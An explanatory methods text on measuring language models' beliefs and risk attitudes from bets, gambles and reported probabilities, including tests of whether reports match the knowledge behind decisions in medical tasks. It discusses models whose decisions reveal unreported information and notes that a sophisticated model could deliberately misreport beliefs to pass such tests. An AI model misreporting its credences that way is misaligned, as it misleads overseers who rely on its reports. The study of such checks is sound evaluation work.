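> Your aim is to lose as few points as possible on average. Every point counts the same, however many you lose and whether or not the event happens. If you choose ACT and the event does not happen, you lose 100 points. If you choose HOLD and the event happens, you lose 1,000 points. Otherwise you lose nothing. Answer ACT or HOLD.

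For gambles with several outcomes, the researcher can also tell the model that the amounts are changes to its wealth and that the listed outcomes cover every possibility. Both details come from the prompt in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026).

Before using the instruction on E, the researcher should test it on events with known chances:

1. Let the event be a draw from 100 numbered tickets, and state how many of them count. Use thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 and chances halfway between them, such as 35%, so that no choice is a tie. At 35%, an obedient model chooses ACT up to a threshold of 0.3 and HOLD from 0.4.

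2. Repeat the choices without the instruction. Some models choose by expected value anyway. In the experiment by Marks and Vollberg, GPT-5 nano took 99.9% of the gambles with a higher expected value than the sure option and 0.2% of those with a lower one. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 84% and 11%. A model like GPT-5 nano could pass the first step while ignoring the instruction.

3. Change the instruction so that obedience requires a different choice. If both errors cost 5 points, the threshold is 0.50. Now add that points lost by choosing HOLD count double, which lowers it to 0.33. At a stated chance of 40%, an obedient model changes from HOLD to ACT.

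4. Leave out one of the costs and allow the answer "cannot decide". The untrained models of Yamin and colleagues, answering immediately, correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, in only 11% to 43% of prompts. A model that decides anyway must be filling in a cost of its own, and it may also do so when the prompt states one.

5. Compare the switching points with the stated chances. Kumaran and colleagues describe this relation with a shift and a scale, so that the switching point is the shift plus the scale times the confidence. Perfect obedience means a shift of 0 and a scale of 1. If the shift is 0.25 and the scale is 0.5, a switch at 0.45 corresponds to a stated chance of 0.40. The researcher can use this line to correct bets on E only if it also holds when nobody states the chance.

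6. Test that condition by replacing the stated chance with a list of past outcomes, and then with questions whose answers the researcher knows. For the questions, compare the inferred credences with how often the model is right. A mismatch could be overconfidence instead of disobedience, but a switching point that stays the same for easy and hard questions shows that the model is not applying the costs to its own credence.

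## Estimating risk attitude and belief together

A researcher can estimate a model's own risk attitude and its credences from one set of choices, instead of telling the model how to value points. Some of the choices are gambles with stated chances, which show how the model values points and how erratically it chooses. The rest are bets on events, where the credences are the only new unknowns. Andersen, Fountain and colleagues explain in *Inferring beliefs as subjectively imprecise probabilities* (2011) that the two kinds of choice differ only in that the probability is given in a gamble but has to be estimated in a bet.

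### One likelihood for both kinds of choice

Suppose each question offers either a sure m points or a gamble that pays x points with a stated chance p and otherwise nothing. If utility has the form x^α, the logit choice rule gives the probability that the model takes the gamble:

P = Λ(k·(p·x^α − m^α)), where Λ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

A large k means that the model nearly always picks the option with the higher utility. For a bet that pays x points if E occurs, the researcher replaces p with the model's unknown credence in E:

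Q = Λ(k·(p_E·x^α − m^α))

The likelihood is the probability of the model's whole record of answers, given values for the unknowns. Let y be 1 if the model takes the gamble or bet and 0 if it takes the sure points. Then

L(α, k, p_E) = ∏ᵢ Pᵢ^yᵢ·(1 − Pᵢ)^(1−yᵢ) × ∏ⱼ Qⱼ^yⱼ·(1 − Qⱼ)^(1−yⱼ)

where i runs over the gambles and j over the bets. The estimates are the values of α, k and p_E that make L as large as possible. Each further event adds one credence to estimate, while α and k stay the same for all of them.

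Bets of this kind on E alone would not be enough to separate risk attitude from belief. If the model is indifferent between a sure 36 points and 100 points if E occurs, every pair of α and p_E with p_E = 0.36^α fits equally well. Estimating α from the gambles identifies the right pair. If α is 0.5, the credence in E is 0.60. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* specifies a joint model of this type, in which both parts share utilities and sensitivity to differences in utility.

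Using the same α and k for gambles and bets is justified only if the model treats the two alike. Points must have the same value in both, so the researcher should use the same payoffs, wording and persona. The value of a prize must not depend on whether E occurs. The model must also treat a credence as it treats a stated chance of the same size, because otherwise a dislike of unstated chances will look like a low credence. Finally, the credence must not change with the payoffs. In *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, reported probabilities did change with the payoffs.

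A difference in k between gambles and bets distorts the inferred credence most when there are few offers. Suppose the square-root agent's k is 1 for gambles but 0.5 for bets, and the only sure alternative is 25 points. The agent takes the bet on E 62% of the time, and a researcher who assumes k is 1 for both infers a credence of 0.55 instead of 0.60. If the offers include sure amounts both above and below 36 points, the researcher can estimate a separate k for the bets and recover the right credence.

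### How an error in the exponent carries over

If the exponent lies somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, a bet of 100 points on E that is worth a sure 36 implies a credence anywhere from 0.66 down to 0.54. For small errors,

change in p_E ≈ p_E · ln(m/x) · change in α

which here is −0.61 times the change in the exponent. A standard error of 0.05 in the exponent therefore contributes about 0.03 to the standard error of the credence. If the 36 points also have a standard error of 3 points, that contributes another 0.025, and the two combine to 0.04 if they are independent. A researcher who treats the exponent as known would report only 0.025. The joint likelihood gives the larger figure because it estimates everything at once.

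Some extra choices narrow the range much more than others:

- Gambles with a stated chance close to the suspected credence. If the model also values a stated 60% chance of 100 points at 36, that chance is its matching probability for E, which does not depend on the exponent.
- Bets against E. The square-root agent values 100 points if E does not occur at 16. The credences in E and its negation then add up to 0.36^α + 0.16^α, which is 1.15 at an exponent of 0.4, 0.87 at 0.6, and 1 only at 0.5. This fixes the exponent without any stated chances, but it assumes that the credences are coherent. If the gambles give a different exponent, something in the model of choice is wrong.
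- Bets with two prizes close together, such as the earlier one on E that pays 100 or 64 points. Exponents from 0.4 to 0.6 then imply credences between 0.595 and 0.605. But the prizes differ by only 2 units of utility instead of 10, so the researcher needs about 25 times as many answers to get the same precision.

### The method in experiments with people

In *Estimating Subjective Probabilities*, Andersen, Fountain and colleagues (2010) used the joint design with 140 students in the week before the 2008 US presidential election. Each student made 45 choices between lotteries with prizes of up to $100. Each also reported probabilities for several events and earned money according to a scoring rule. Half of the students had a quadratic rule, which pays 100 − 100(1 − y)² dollars for a report of y if the event occurs and 100 − 100y² dollars if it does not. A report of 0.75 pays $93.75 if the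 event occurs and $43.75 if it does not, while a report of 0.50 pays $75 either way.

The safe payment attracts anyone who dislikes risk. With a credence of 0.80, the square-root agent would report only about 0.74. The other students had a linear rule, which also moves risk-averse people's reports toward 0.50.

The lottery choices showed moderate risk aversion, with a relative risk aversion of 0.49 at 25 dollars and 0.81 at 100 dollars. Andersen and colleagues then estimated the credences behind the reports under two theories, expected utility and rank-dependent utility. Rank-dependent utility allows for probability weighting, and they fitted it with the weighting function p^0.72.

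| Event | Average report | Credence, expected utility | Credence, rank-dependent utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random man outscores a random woman on an empathy test | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| A Democrat wins the presidency | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| The winner leads by at least 5 points | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| The winner leads by at least 10 points | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

Both the correction for risk attitude and the choice of theory have a large effect on the estimates for the most and least likely events and a small effect on the others. The two theories' estimates for a Democratic victory differ by 13 percentage points, although the standard error under expected utility is only about 3 points. Rank-dependent utility fitted the lottery choices better, but its credences depend on the assumption that people weight their own beliefs as they weight stated chances. Prediction market prices implied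 about an 85% chance of an Obama victory, but they don't show which estimate is right because they also depend on the traders' risk attitudes.

Andersen and colleagues also measured how much uncertainty about risk attitudes adds to uncertainty about credences. In one estimate for the 5-point lead, the credence was 0.730 with a standard error of 0.079. When they fixed all the other parameters at their best estimates, the credence stayed the same but the standard error fell to 0.054, which made the estimate look more precise than it was.

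The 2011 experiment used actual bets. Participants watched a rotating cage of 60 orange and white balls for about ten seconds, then chose which color to bet on with each of several bookies. One bookie paid 10 dollars for a winning dollar on orange and 1.11 for a winning dollar on white. With these payoffs, a risk-neutral person bets on orange at any credence above 0.10, but the square-root agent does so only above 0.25. A bet on white could therefore come from caution or from a low credence in orange, and the experiment used the lotteries to distinguish the two.

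Andersen and colleagues also modelled the credence as a spread of values instead of one number, which described some beliefs better. One interpretation is that each bettor draws a credence from this spread and then acts on it as if it were exact. This could be a good description of a language model that reasons before it answers, since its reasoning differs from run to run.

### One belief behind sixteen answers

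Smolin and Wilder tested whether a single number per case can account for all of a language model's answers about that case. They used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model judged from a patient's profile whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to find out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and judged whether a certain player was one. In the third, it predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would have the higher average outcome.

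Nine models, from Gemma 3 (4B) to GPT-5.6 Terra, answered 16 prompts about each case, reasoning before each answer. For three prompts, they gave a probability, once as a number, once as a range and once on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". For a fourth, they made a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve prompts covered four decision thresholds (5%, 10%, 20% and 33.3%), each worded as an instruction, as error costs and as a bet.

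The statistical model gives each case a latent belief z between 0 and 1. For each decision prompt j, the log-odds of acting are

a_j + b_j·ln(z/(1 − z)), with b_j above zero

so a higher belief always makes the model more likely to act, and the fitted threshold is the value of z at which it acts half the time. The reported probability varies around z, with z as its average. Smolin and Wilder estimated these relationships on part of the cases. On new cases, they inferred z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest.

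For highly capable models, the predictions ranked 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly, where guessing would get 50%, and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Neither a second latent number per case nor more flexible curves improved the predictions. For the best models, the reported probability alone gave more than 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers together. Weaker models were much less predictable, and their reported probabilities summarized their decisions less well.

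Smolin and Wilder also tested whether the fit carried over to new kinds of questions. They estimated a shared decision rule from two of the three wordings, or two of the three domains, and applied it to the third. Predictions for the most capable models stayed accurate, explaining roughly 60% to 80% of the variation. Predictions for weaker models became significantly worse, so an observer would need examples of each kind of decision to predict what those models do.

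### What the reported probability does in that fit

This is strong evidence that the answers of capable models depend on one quantity per case. But bets alone do not determine that quantity, because the reported probabilities fix its scale. Without them, the researcher could replace ln(z/(1 − z)) with any increasing linear function of itself, adjust a_j and b_j to match, and predict the same decisions. The decisions would still show which patients the model considers more likely to be ill, but not whether a particular credence is 0.20 or 0.40.

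For weaker models, the fitted thresholds were often higher for bets than for the equivalent instructions. A lambda of 2.25 would raise the threshold for a bet that wins two points or loses one from 0.33 to 0.53. But a risk-neutral model would also show a threshold of 0.53 if the log-odds of its reported probabilities were 0.8 above those of its credence. Inflated reports would normally raise the thresholds for all three wordings, so a difference between wordings is better evidence about bets than the level of any one threshold. An exception is a model that works out its reported probability when the prompt mentions a threshold but relies on something else when it bets.

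The four sets of odds could also help separate loss aversion from curvature. If gains and losses share the exponent α, the threshold for a bet that wins r points or loses one has log-odds ln λ − α·ln r. The table gives the thresholds for three agents.

| Points won for each point at risk | Risk neutral | Square-root values, λ = 1 | Linear values, λ = 2.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
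| 4 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 19 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.11 |

Loss aversion raises every threshold by the same amount in log-odds, while curvature matters more at long odds. A general reluctance to bet could look like loss aversion, so the researcher would have to test for this reluctance separately.

Smolin and Wilder also checked whether a model has one belief about a case or a different one in each run. For 30 cases per domain, they had Gemma 3 (12B) and DeepSeek V3.2 write several separate lines of reasoning about each case, then asked for a probability several times after each line. Typically, about half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case came from differences between the lines of reasoning. Decisions and reports that followed the same line generally predicted each other better than those that followed different lines.

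The joint likelihood assumes one credence per event. If the credence differs between runs, the model's bets will look noisier than its gambles, and the fitted k for bets will be lower. The researcher can either estimate a spread of credences, as Andersen and colleagues did, or have the model reason once and then offer each bet in a separate copy of that conversation.

### Inferring error costs from reported probabilities

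Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, treated the probabilities that models reported as their beliefs and used them to infer the models' values. Four models decided whether patients had heart disease, diabetes, or one of two childhood conditions. They could diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer. Yamin and colleagues asked for the probability of disease in a separate prompt and then estimated how much weight each model gave to avoiding a false alarm, a miss and a deferral.

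Deferring costs c_D whether or not the patient is ill. If c_FP and c_FN are again the costs of a false alarm and a miss, an agent that minimizes expected cost defers when the probability of disease is between c_D/c_FN and 1 − c_D/c_FP. If a model defers between 0.05 and 0.80, a false alarm costs five times as much as deferring, and a miss costs four times as much as a false alarm. Only these ratios are meaningful, because doubling all the costs and the noise would leave the choices unchanged.

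The table gives the share of decisions that match what a model should do given its probabilities and costs. The first column uses the costs the model described when asked. The other columns use costs that Yamin and colleagues fitted to the decisions.

| Model | Self-described costs | Plain prompt | Prompt with the model's own reported probability | Prompt with a cost function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
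| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% | 100% | 77% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% | 87% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 73% | 95% | 74% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% | 85% | 77% |

The models described their own costs inaccurately, often overstating how much worse they treated a miss than a false alarm. The fitted costs did better, but not every score for the plain prompt is evidence of coherent goals. In some tasks, models deferred on nearly every patient, and a low enough cost of deferring would explain any such record. The plain prompt also asked whether the model could make a decision, which a model might treat as a question about the evidence and answer without weighing any costs.

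Telling the models which costs to use worked only partly. The inferred ratios usually moved toward the target, but they moved away from it in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning. DeepSeek-R1's ratios moved away most often. Yamin and colleagues also predicted how much each instruction would reduce the cost of a model's decisions. The predicted and actual reductions had a correlation of 0.56 when they assumed that the model adopted the new costs exactly. The correlation rose to 0.91 when they used costs fitted to the new decisions, but this tests fit more than prediction because the costs were estimated from the same decisions.

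Giving models their own reported probabilities changed their decisions substantially, and they deferred less. Yamin and colleagues conclude that stating a probability changes the models' effective preferences. Another explanation is that the earlier decisions did not depend on the reported probability. A dislike of unstated chances would also have this effect, since it makes deferring more attractive until the prompt includes a number. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because its analysis uses the reported probability as the model's belief throughout.

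The paper's checks address random errors in the reports. Noise that moved the probabilities by about 10% on average changed the median cost ratios for the plain prompt by at most 2.5%, and averaging five reports changed them by less than 2%. A systematic error would matter more. If, in the example above, a report of 0.05 corresponds to a credence of 0.10 and the upper limit is correct, a miss is only twice as bad as a false alarm.

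*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) also separates how risky a model considers a situation from how cautiously it acts. For each of three tasks, it fits a curve relating perceived risk to the model's decisions. The curve's position represents how cautious the model is in general, and its slope represents how strongly its decisions respond to perceived risk. All the models became more cautious as perceived risk rose, but their ranking by slope changed between tasks. A value of k from one task may therefore not hold in another.

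### Preferences and mistakes in games

A player's choice in a game depends on both what it wants and what it expects the other player to do. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) removed most of the uncertainty about the other player by giving it a fixed rule and disclosing that rule in the prompt. Three open models played a public goods game, a game in which low contributions could cause a shared loss, and a game about using a common resource.

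Abels and colleagues estimated how much weight each model gave to its own payoff, its partner's payoff, equality and the environment. At the same time, they estimated the ways it fell short of choosing the best action: inconsistent choices, discounting of later rounds, short-sighted planning, a habit of repeating moves, and random lapses. Only the ratios of the preference weights matter, as with the error costs, so they required the weights to add up to 1.

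Estimating preferences and mistakes together predicted new choices better than assuming near-perfect decisions, and better than assuming that each model had exactly the preferences its persona called for. Estimates from one game usually predicted the chosen action in another at least as accurately as a perfect planner with the intended preferences did.

Preferences from standard tests did not carry over as well. Without a persona, all three models valued their own and their partner's payoffs about equally in 15 tests, but in the games they gave almost no weight to the partner's. The difference remained in final rounds, so poor planning for later rounds cannot explain it. In the joint design, a utility function estimated from simple questions may therefore not apply to decisions with more context.

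Abels and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not guaranteed to separate preferences from decision-making uniquely. Their utility function, for example, is linear in payoffs and has no term for risk aversion. In the shared-loss game, a risk-averse model would contribute more to avoid the loss. Since contributions also helped the environment, the fitted environmental weight could partly reflect risk aversion. All three models had a higher environmental weight in that game than in the resource game, though the games also differ in other ways.

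### Comparing the assumptions

Each study makes an assumption about one part of the problem in order to estimate the rest. The last column gives a result that would count against that assumption.

| Study | Takes as given | Estimates | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andersen and colleagues | People treat their credences like stated chances | Utility, weighting, noise and credences | Credences in an event and its negation do not add up to 1 |
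| Smolin and Wilder | Reported probabilities equal the belief on average | One belief per case and a threshold per prompt | Thresholds for all wordings differ from the instructed ones in the same direction |
| Yamin and colleagues | The reported probability is the belief | Ratios of error costs | Costs change when the prompt repeats the model's own report |
| Abels and colleagues | The model relies on the disclosed rule, and its utility is linear in payoffs | Preference weights and decision errors | Weights change from game to game |

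The warning signs for Yamin and colleagues and for Abels and colleagues both appeared, but neither shows which assumption failed. A good fit doesn't rule out a failure either, since Andersen and colleagues inferred different credences from the same reports under their two theories.

To measure beliefs without relying on reports, Smolin and Wilder's set of prompts would need to include bets on a patient drawn at random from a group in which a stated share has the disease. Suppose a model accepts the two-for-one bet once that share exceeds 40%. If it treats its own credences like stated chances, its credence in disease is 0.40 for any patient on whom it is just willing to bet. If it reports 0.50 for such patients, either the reports are too high or the model dislikes unstated chances. Bets that the patient is healthy, matched to stated chances in the same way, can help distinguish these cases.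 The two matched chances would add up to 1 if the only problem were inflated reports, and to less than 1 if the model disliked unstated chances.

Before offering these bets to a model, the researcher should simulate answers from the square-root agent, with realistic noise, and run the estimation on them. If the estimation does not return an exponent near 0.50 and a credence near 0.60, the battery needs different choices. With the real model, the researcher should leave some prizes and wordings out of the fit, then use the fit to predict the model's answers to them. If it predicts answers to the gambles well but not to the bets, the model probably does not treat the two alike, and the researcher should not use the estimated credences.

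## Testing reported probabilities without assuming a utility function

The designs so far infer a credence from choices, and most of them need an assumption about how the agent values points or errors. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from the probability that a model reports and tests it against the model's decisions. The test is whether any roughly rational agent could hold the reported probabilities as its beliefs and act as the model does. The agent may have any utility function, as long as utility depends only on the action and the outcome. If no such agent exists, the reported probabilities are not the beliefs behind the model's decisions.

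### Which agents count as roughly rational

Language models don't always repeat their answers, so Yamin and colleagues do not require the agent to pick the best action every time. Their agent gives each action a a probability λ_a, and chooses these probabilities to maximize

Σ λ_a·EU(a) − C(λ)

Here EU(a) is the expected utility of action a under the agent's beliefs, and C is a strictly convex function that penalizes some mixtures of actions more than others. If C is Σ λ_a·ln λ_a, the agent follows the logit choice rule. Other versions of C describe an agent that is reluctant to depart from a default policy, or one that guards against the worst of several possible utility functions.

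Utility can depend on the outcome in any way, so the definition covers an agent whose prizes are worth more if the event occurs. But utility can't depend on the evidence. If it could, every record of decisions would pass, because we could always invent an agent that needs no beliefs and gets one unit of utility for doing whatever the model did in each case.

### The independence test

Suppose an agent reads about patients and either diagnoses a disease or rules it out.

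1. The evidence affects the agent's expected utilities only through its credence that the patient is ill. If it has the same credence for two patients, each action has the same expected utility for both.
2. It therefore diagnoses both patients with the same probability, even if their symptoms differ.
3. Among patients with the same credence, it diagnoses those who are ill exactly as often as those who are healthy. Once we know its credence, its decision tells us nothing more about who is ill.

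In symbols, with A for the action, θ for the outcome and p for the credence:

Pr(A = a | p, θ) = Pr(A = a | p)

We test a model's report by substituting the reported probability for p. In this invented example, a model reports a probability of 0.30 for each of 100 patients, 30 of whom are ill, and diagnoses 40 of the 100.

| Decision | Patients | Ill, if the report is complete | Ill, if the report is incomplete |
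|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose | 40 | 12 (30%) | 20 (50%) |
| Rule out | 60 | 18 (30%) | 10 (17%) |

In the last column, the decisions separate ill patients from healthy ones, although the model reported the same probability for all of them. The model must be using information missing from its report. Perhaps it uses an abnormal heart tracing when it decides, but not when it estimates a probability. The model can pass even if its report is inaccurate. If 60 of the 100 patients were ill, it would still pass as long as the rate was 60% in both rows.

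The test also holds for agents that follow prospect theory rather than expected utility theory, because it assumes only that the agent's belief determines how often it takes each action. Such an agent may distort probabilities and overweight losses, but it does so in the same way for two patients with the same credence. Loss aversion could make it diagnose 90 of the 100 patients instead of 40, but couldn't help it pick out the ones who are ill. Loss aversion might explain why a model bets against its stated confidence, but it can't explain a failure of the independence test. Neither can position bias, since a preference for the letter A has nothing to do with who is ill.

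### The monotonicity test

A model that reports random numbers and decides at random passes the independence test. Yamin and colleagues therefore also require that, as the reported probability of illness rises, the model's choices shift toward actions that are better if the patient is ill.

For each action, let d_a be its utility if the patient is ill minus its utility if the patient is healthy. Let q_a(p) be the share of cases with a reported probability of p in which the model takes action a. For any two reported probabilities p < p′, the requirement is

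Σ q_a(p)·d_a ≤ Σ q_a(p′)·d_a

and the inequality must be strict if the shares differ. It follows from comparing the agent's behavior at p and at p′. At each credence, the agent does at least as well with its own mixture of actions as it would with the other one. When we add these two comparisons, the C terms cancel and leave

(p′ − p)·Σ (q_a(p′) − q_a(p))·d_a ≥ 0

This argument, unlike the one for independence, relies on expected utility being linear in the credence, so the proof for prospect theory does not cover it.

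The researcher doesn't know the values of d, but can search for them. Yamin and colleagues sort the cases into five bins by reported probability and calculate the share of each action in each bin. A linear program then looks for values of d between 0 and 1 that make the average d rise from every bin to the next. The score, or margin, is the smallest of these rises under the most favorable values. Here is an invented example with three bins and a third action, deferring the decision:

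| Reported probability | Rule out (d = 0) | Defer (d = 0.6) | Diagnose (d = 1) | Average d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 15% | 5% | 0.14 |
| Middle | 30% | 60% | 10% | 0.46 |
| High | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0.78 |

Both rises are 0.32, and no other values of d give a larger margin. A negative margin means no utility function fits. A margin of zero is only a weak pass, because a model whose choices don't depend on its report would also score about zero.

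A model that diagnosed fewer patients as its reported probability of illness rose would still get a positive margin in this search, because the fitted values of d could imply that diagnosing is the better action for healthy patients. A researcher should therefore check that these values make sense.

Yamin and colleagues also prove a converse. If both conditions hold, some agent of this kind, with a slightly weaker requirement on C, believes the reported probabilities and produces the same data. A researcher who has only reports, decisions and outcomes from one task, and assumes nothing more about utility, therefore cannot devise a stricter test.

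### Results in four medical settings

Yamin and colleagues used the four models and four medical settings that *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* later used to estimate error costs. They took heart disease cases from hospital records and diabetes cases from a US health survey. For fever and colic in children, they used networks of probabilities that a pediatric expert had built. Each setting had 200 patients, with five repetitions. The models reported the probability in one conversation and made the decision in another. If a model answered that it could not decide, the researchers counted this as deferring.

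To measure violations of independence, they trained one statistical model to predict illness from the reported probability alone and another to predict it from both that probability and the decision. The table shows the percentage by which adding the decision reduced the squared prediction error. An asterisk means the 95% confidence interval lies above zero.

| Setting | GPT-5, high reasoning | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 4 Scout |
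|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 9.9* | 18.4* | 22.4* | 14.6* |
| Infant crying | 6.9* | 6.3 | −3.5 | 11.1* |
| Childhood fever | 1.9* | −0.1 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Diabetes | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 30.1* |
| Average | 4.9 | 6.2 | 5.1 | 15.2 |

On average, Llama's decisions revealed about three times as much unreported knowledge as those of the stronger models. Most of that difference comes from diabetes. Without it, Llama's average is 10.2 and the other models' averages range from 6.2 to 8.2. Yamin and colleagues conclude that the discrepancies are small for the strongest models, which is fair for three of the settings but not for heart disease, where every model failed clearly. The zeros for diabetes are also less reassuring than they look, because a model's decisions cannot reveal unreported knowledge if they are the same for nearly every patient.

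A second measure, conditional mutual information, estimates how much information the decision adds about the outcome once we know the reported probability. It was above zero in all 16 combinations of model and setting, but it differs from the table on where the problem is worst. For heart disease, DeepSeek-R1 has the smallest violation by this measure but the largest in the table. The prediction errors are probably the better guide, because the researchers never split one patient's five repetitions between training and test data when calculating them. The paper describes this precaution only for the prediction errors.

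The models did better on monotonicity. The margin was clearly positive in nine of the 16 combinations and clearly negative in only one, Llama on childhood fever, at −0.011. On diabetes, no model had a clearly positive margin.

The stronger models did not do better on this test, since Llama's average margin (0.074) was higher than GPT-5's at either setting. But the margins are hard to compare because they can be calculated from different numbers of rises. Five bins give four rises, which cannot add up to more than 1, so the margin cannot exceed 0.25 unless some neighboring bins have identical shares. Llama's margin for infant crying was 0.266, so it was calculated from fewer than four rises, perhaps because Llama's reports clustered on a few values.

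For heart disease, it therefore looks unsafe to treat these models' reports as their beliefs, as the study of error costs did.

### How an honest report can fail

Random noise in the reports can produce a failure of independence. Suppose a model's credence is 0.20 for some patients and 0.40 for others, and both are accurate. It diagnoses whenever its credence is above 0.25, but it sometimes reports 0.30 for patients of either kind. Among patients with a report of 0.30, 40% of those it diagnoses are ill, compared with 20% of the rest. The decisions therefore contain information about illness that the report lacks, even though the model has only one credence per patient and is not deliberately concealing it.

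Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) show how serious this problem can be in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*. In their simulation, hot days increase both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. When they controlled for people's rough ratings of the heat instead of the actual temperature, sales still appeared to predict deaths in 92% of 10,000 simulated samples. Larger samples make such false findings more common. In the medical study, a model's repeated reports for the same patient typically varied by about 0.10, so noise could explain part of the violations. Averaging several reports per patient before running the test would reduce this noise.

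Smolin and Wilder also reduced the noise by running the independence test on the belief they had inferred from all 16 of a model's answers about a case. They measured the remaining link between decision and outcome as a share of the outcome's overall rate. The incomplete report in the invented table above would score 27%. Highly capable models averaged below 5%, which in that example would mean a gap of about six percentage points, instead of 33, between the illness rates of diagnosed and undiagnosed patients. But the inferred belief is based partly on the decision being tested, which may make the remaining link look weaker than it is.

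A model can also fail the test because its values depend on the evidence. It might diagnose hospital inpatients more readily because it considers a missed disease worse for them, not because it thinks they are more likely to be ill. If inpatients are in fact ill more often than other patients with the same report, the model's decisions will predict illness better than its report does, though the report could still be honest but mistaken. Yamin and colleagues accept this limit, because data of this kind cannot distinguish such a model from one that knows more than it reports.

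*The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (2018) proves that if the variable we hold fixed is continuous, no test that limits false alarms in every possible case can detect any violation better than chance. Researchers therefore need a further assumption, such as that the illness rate changes smoothly with the reported probability. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2026) reviews methods that use such assumptions. Asking the model for multiples of 0.05 would give many patients exactly the same report, but the rounding hides differences in belief that the decisions may then reveal.

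### What a pass leaves open

A model can pass both tests and still report probabilities that differ from its credences. When there are only two possible outcomes, the tests depend only on which cases share a report and on how the reports are ranked. An agent that always reports the square of its credence, such as 0.36 for E when its credence is 0.60, would pass both tests, because squaring keeps the order and never gives two different credences the same report. The tests therefore show at most that the reports group and rank cases as the model's beliefs do, so they cannot replace a measurement of credence from bets.

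For the same reason, recalibrating the reports cannot fix a failure of independence. Yamin and colleagues tried this with a method that adjusts reports to match observed frequencies while preserving their order. The estimated violations remained, and grew in 15 of the 16 combinations. The method can give neighboring reports the same value, which discards information.

The independence test also misses the opposite mismatch, where decisions use only part of the information in the report and otherwise vary at random. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, looked for this in emergency triage, assuming only two losses, one from a missed emergency and one from an unnecessary referral. In an earlier evaluation, the consumer service ChatGPT Health had recognized 48% of emergencies, with false alarms for about 10% of other patients. Decisions based on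 the probabilities given by GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind the service, would have caught more emergencies at the same rate of false alarms. The comparison is imperfect because the service's instructions are unknown. Stronger models, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Fable 5, made decisions closer to the best possible given their reported probabilities.

Passing the decision tests also doesn't mean that a model's reports obey the rules of probability. If a model assigns a 30% chance that a patient smokes, and reports a 50% chance of illness if the patient smokes and 20% if not, it should report a 29% chance when it isn't told whether the patient smokes. All the models in the medical study broke this rule by much more than a statistical baseline did, and the ones that did well on the decision tests did not consistently follow it more closely. A sufficiently sophisticated model could also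 pass while deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

The independence test requires knowing the true outcomes of many cases. A researcher can apply it to past patients or resolved forecasting questions, but not to a single future event such as a model's own replacement. The monotonicity test needs only reports and decisions, so it works even when the outcomes are unknown.
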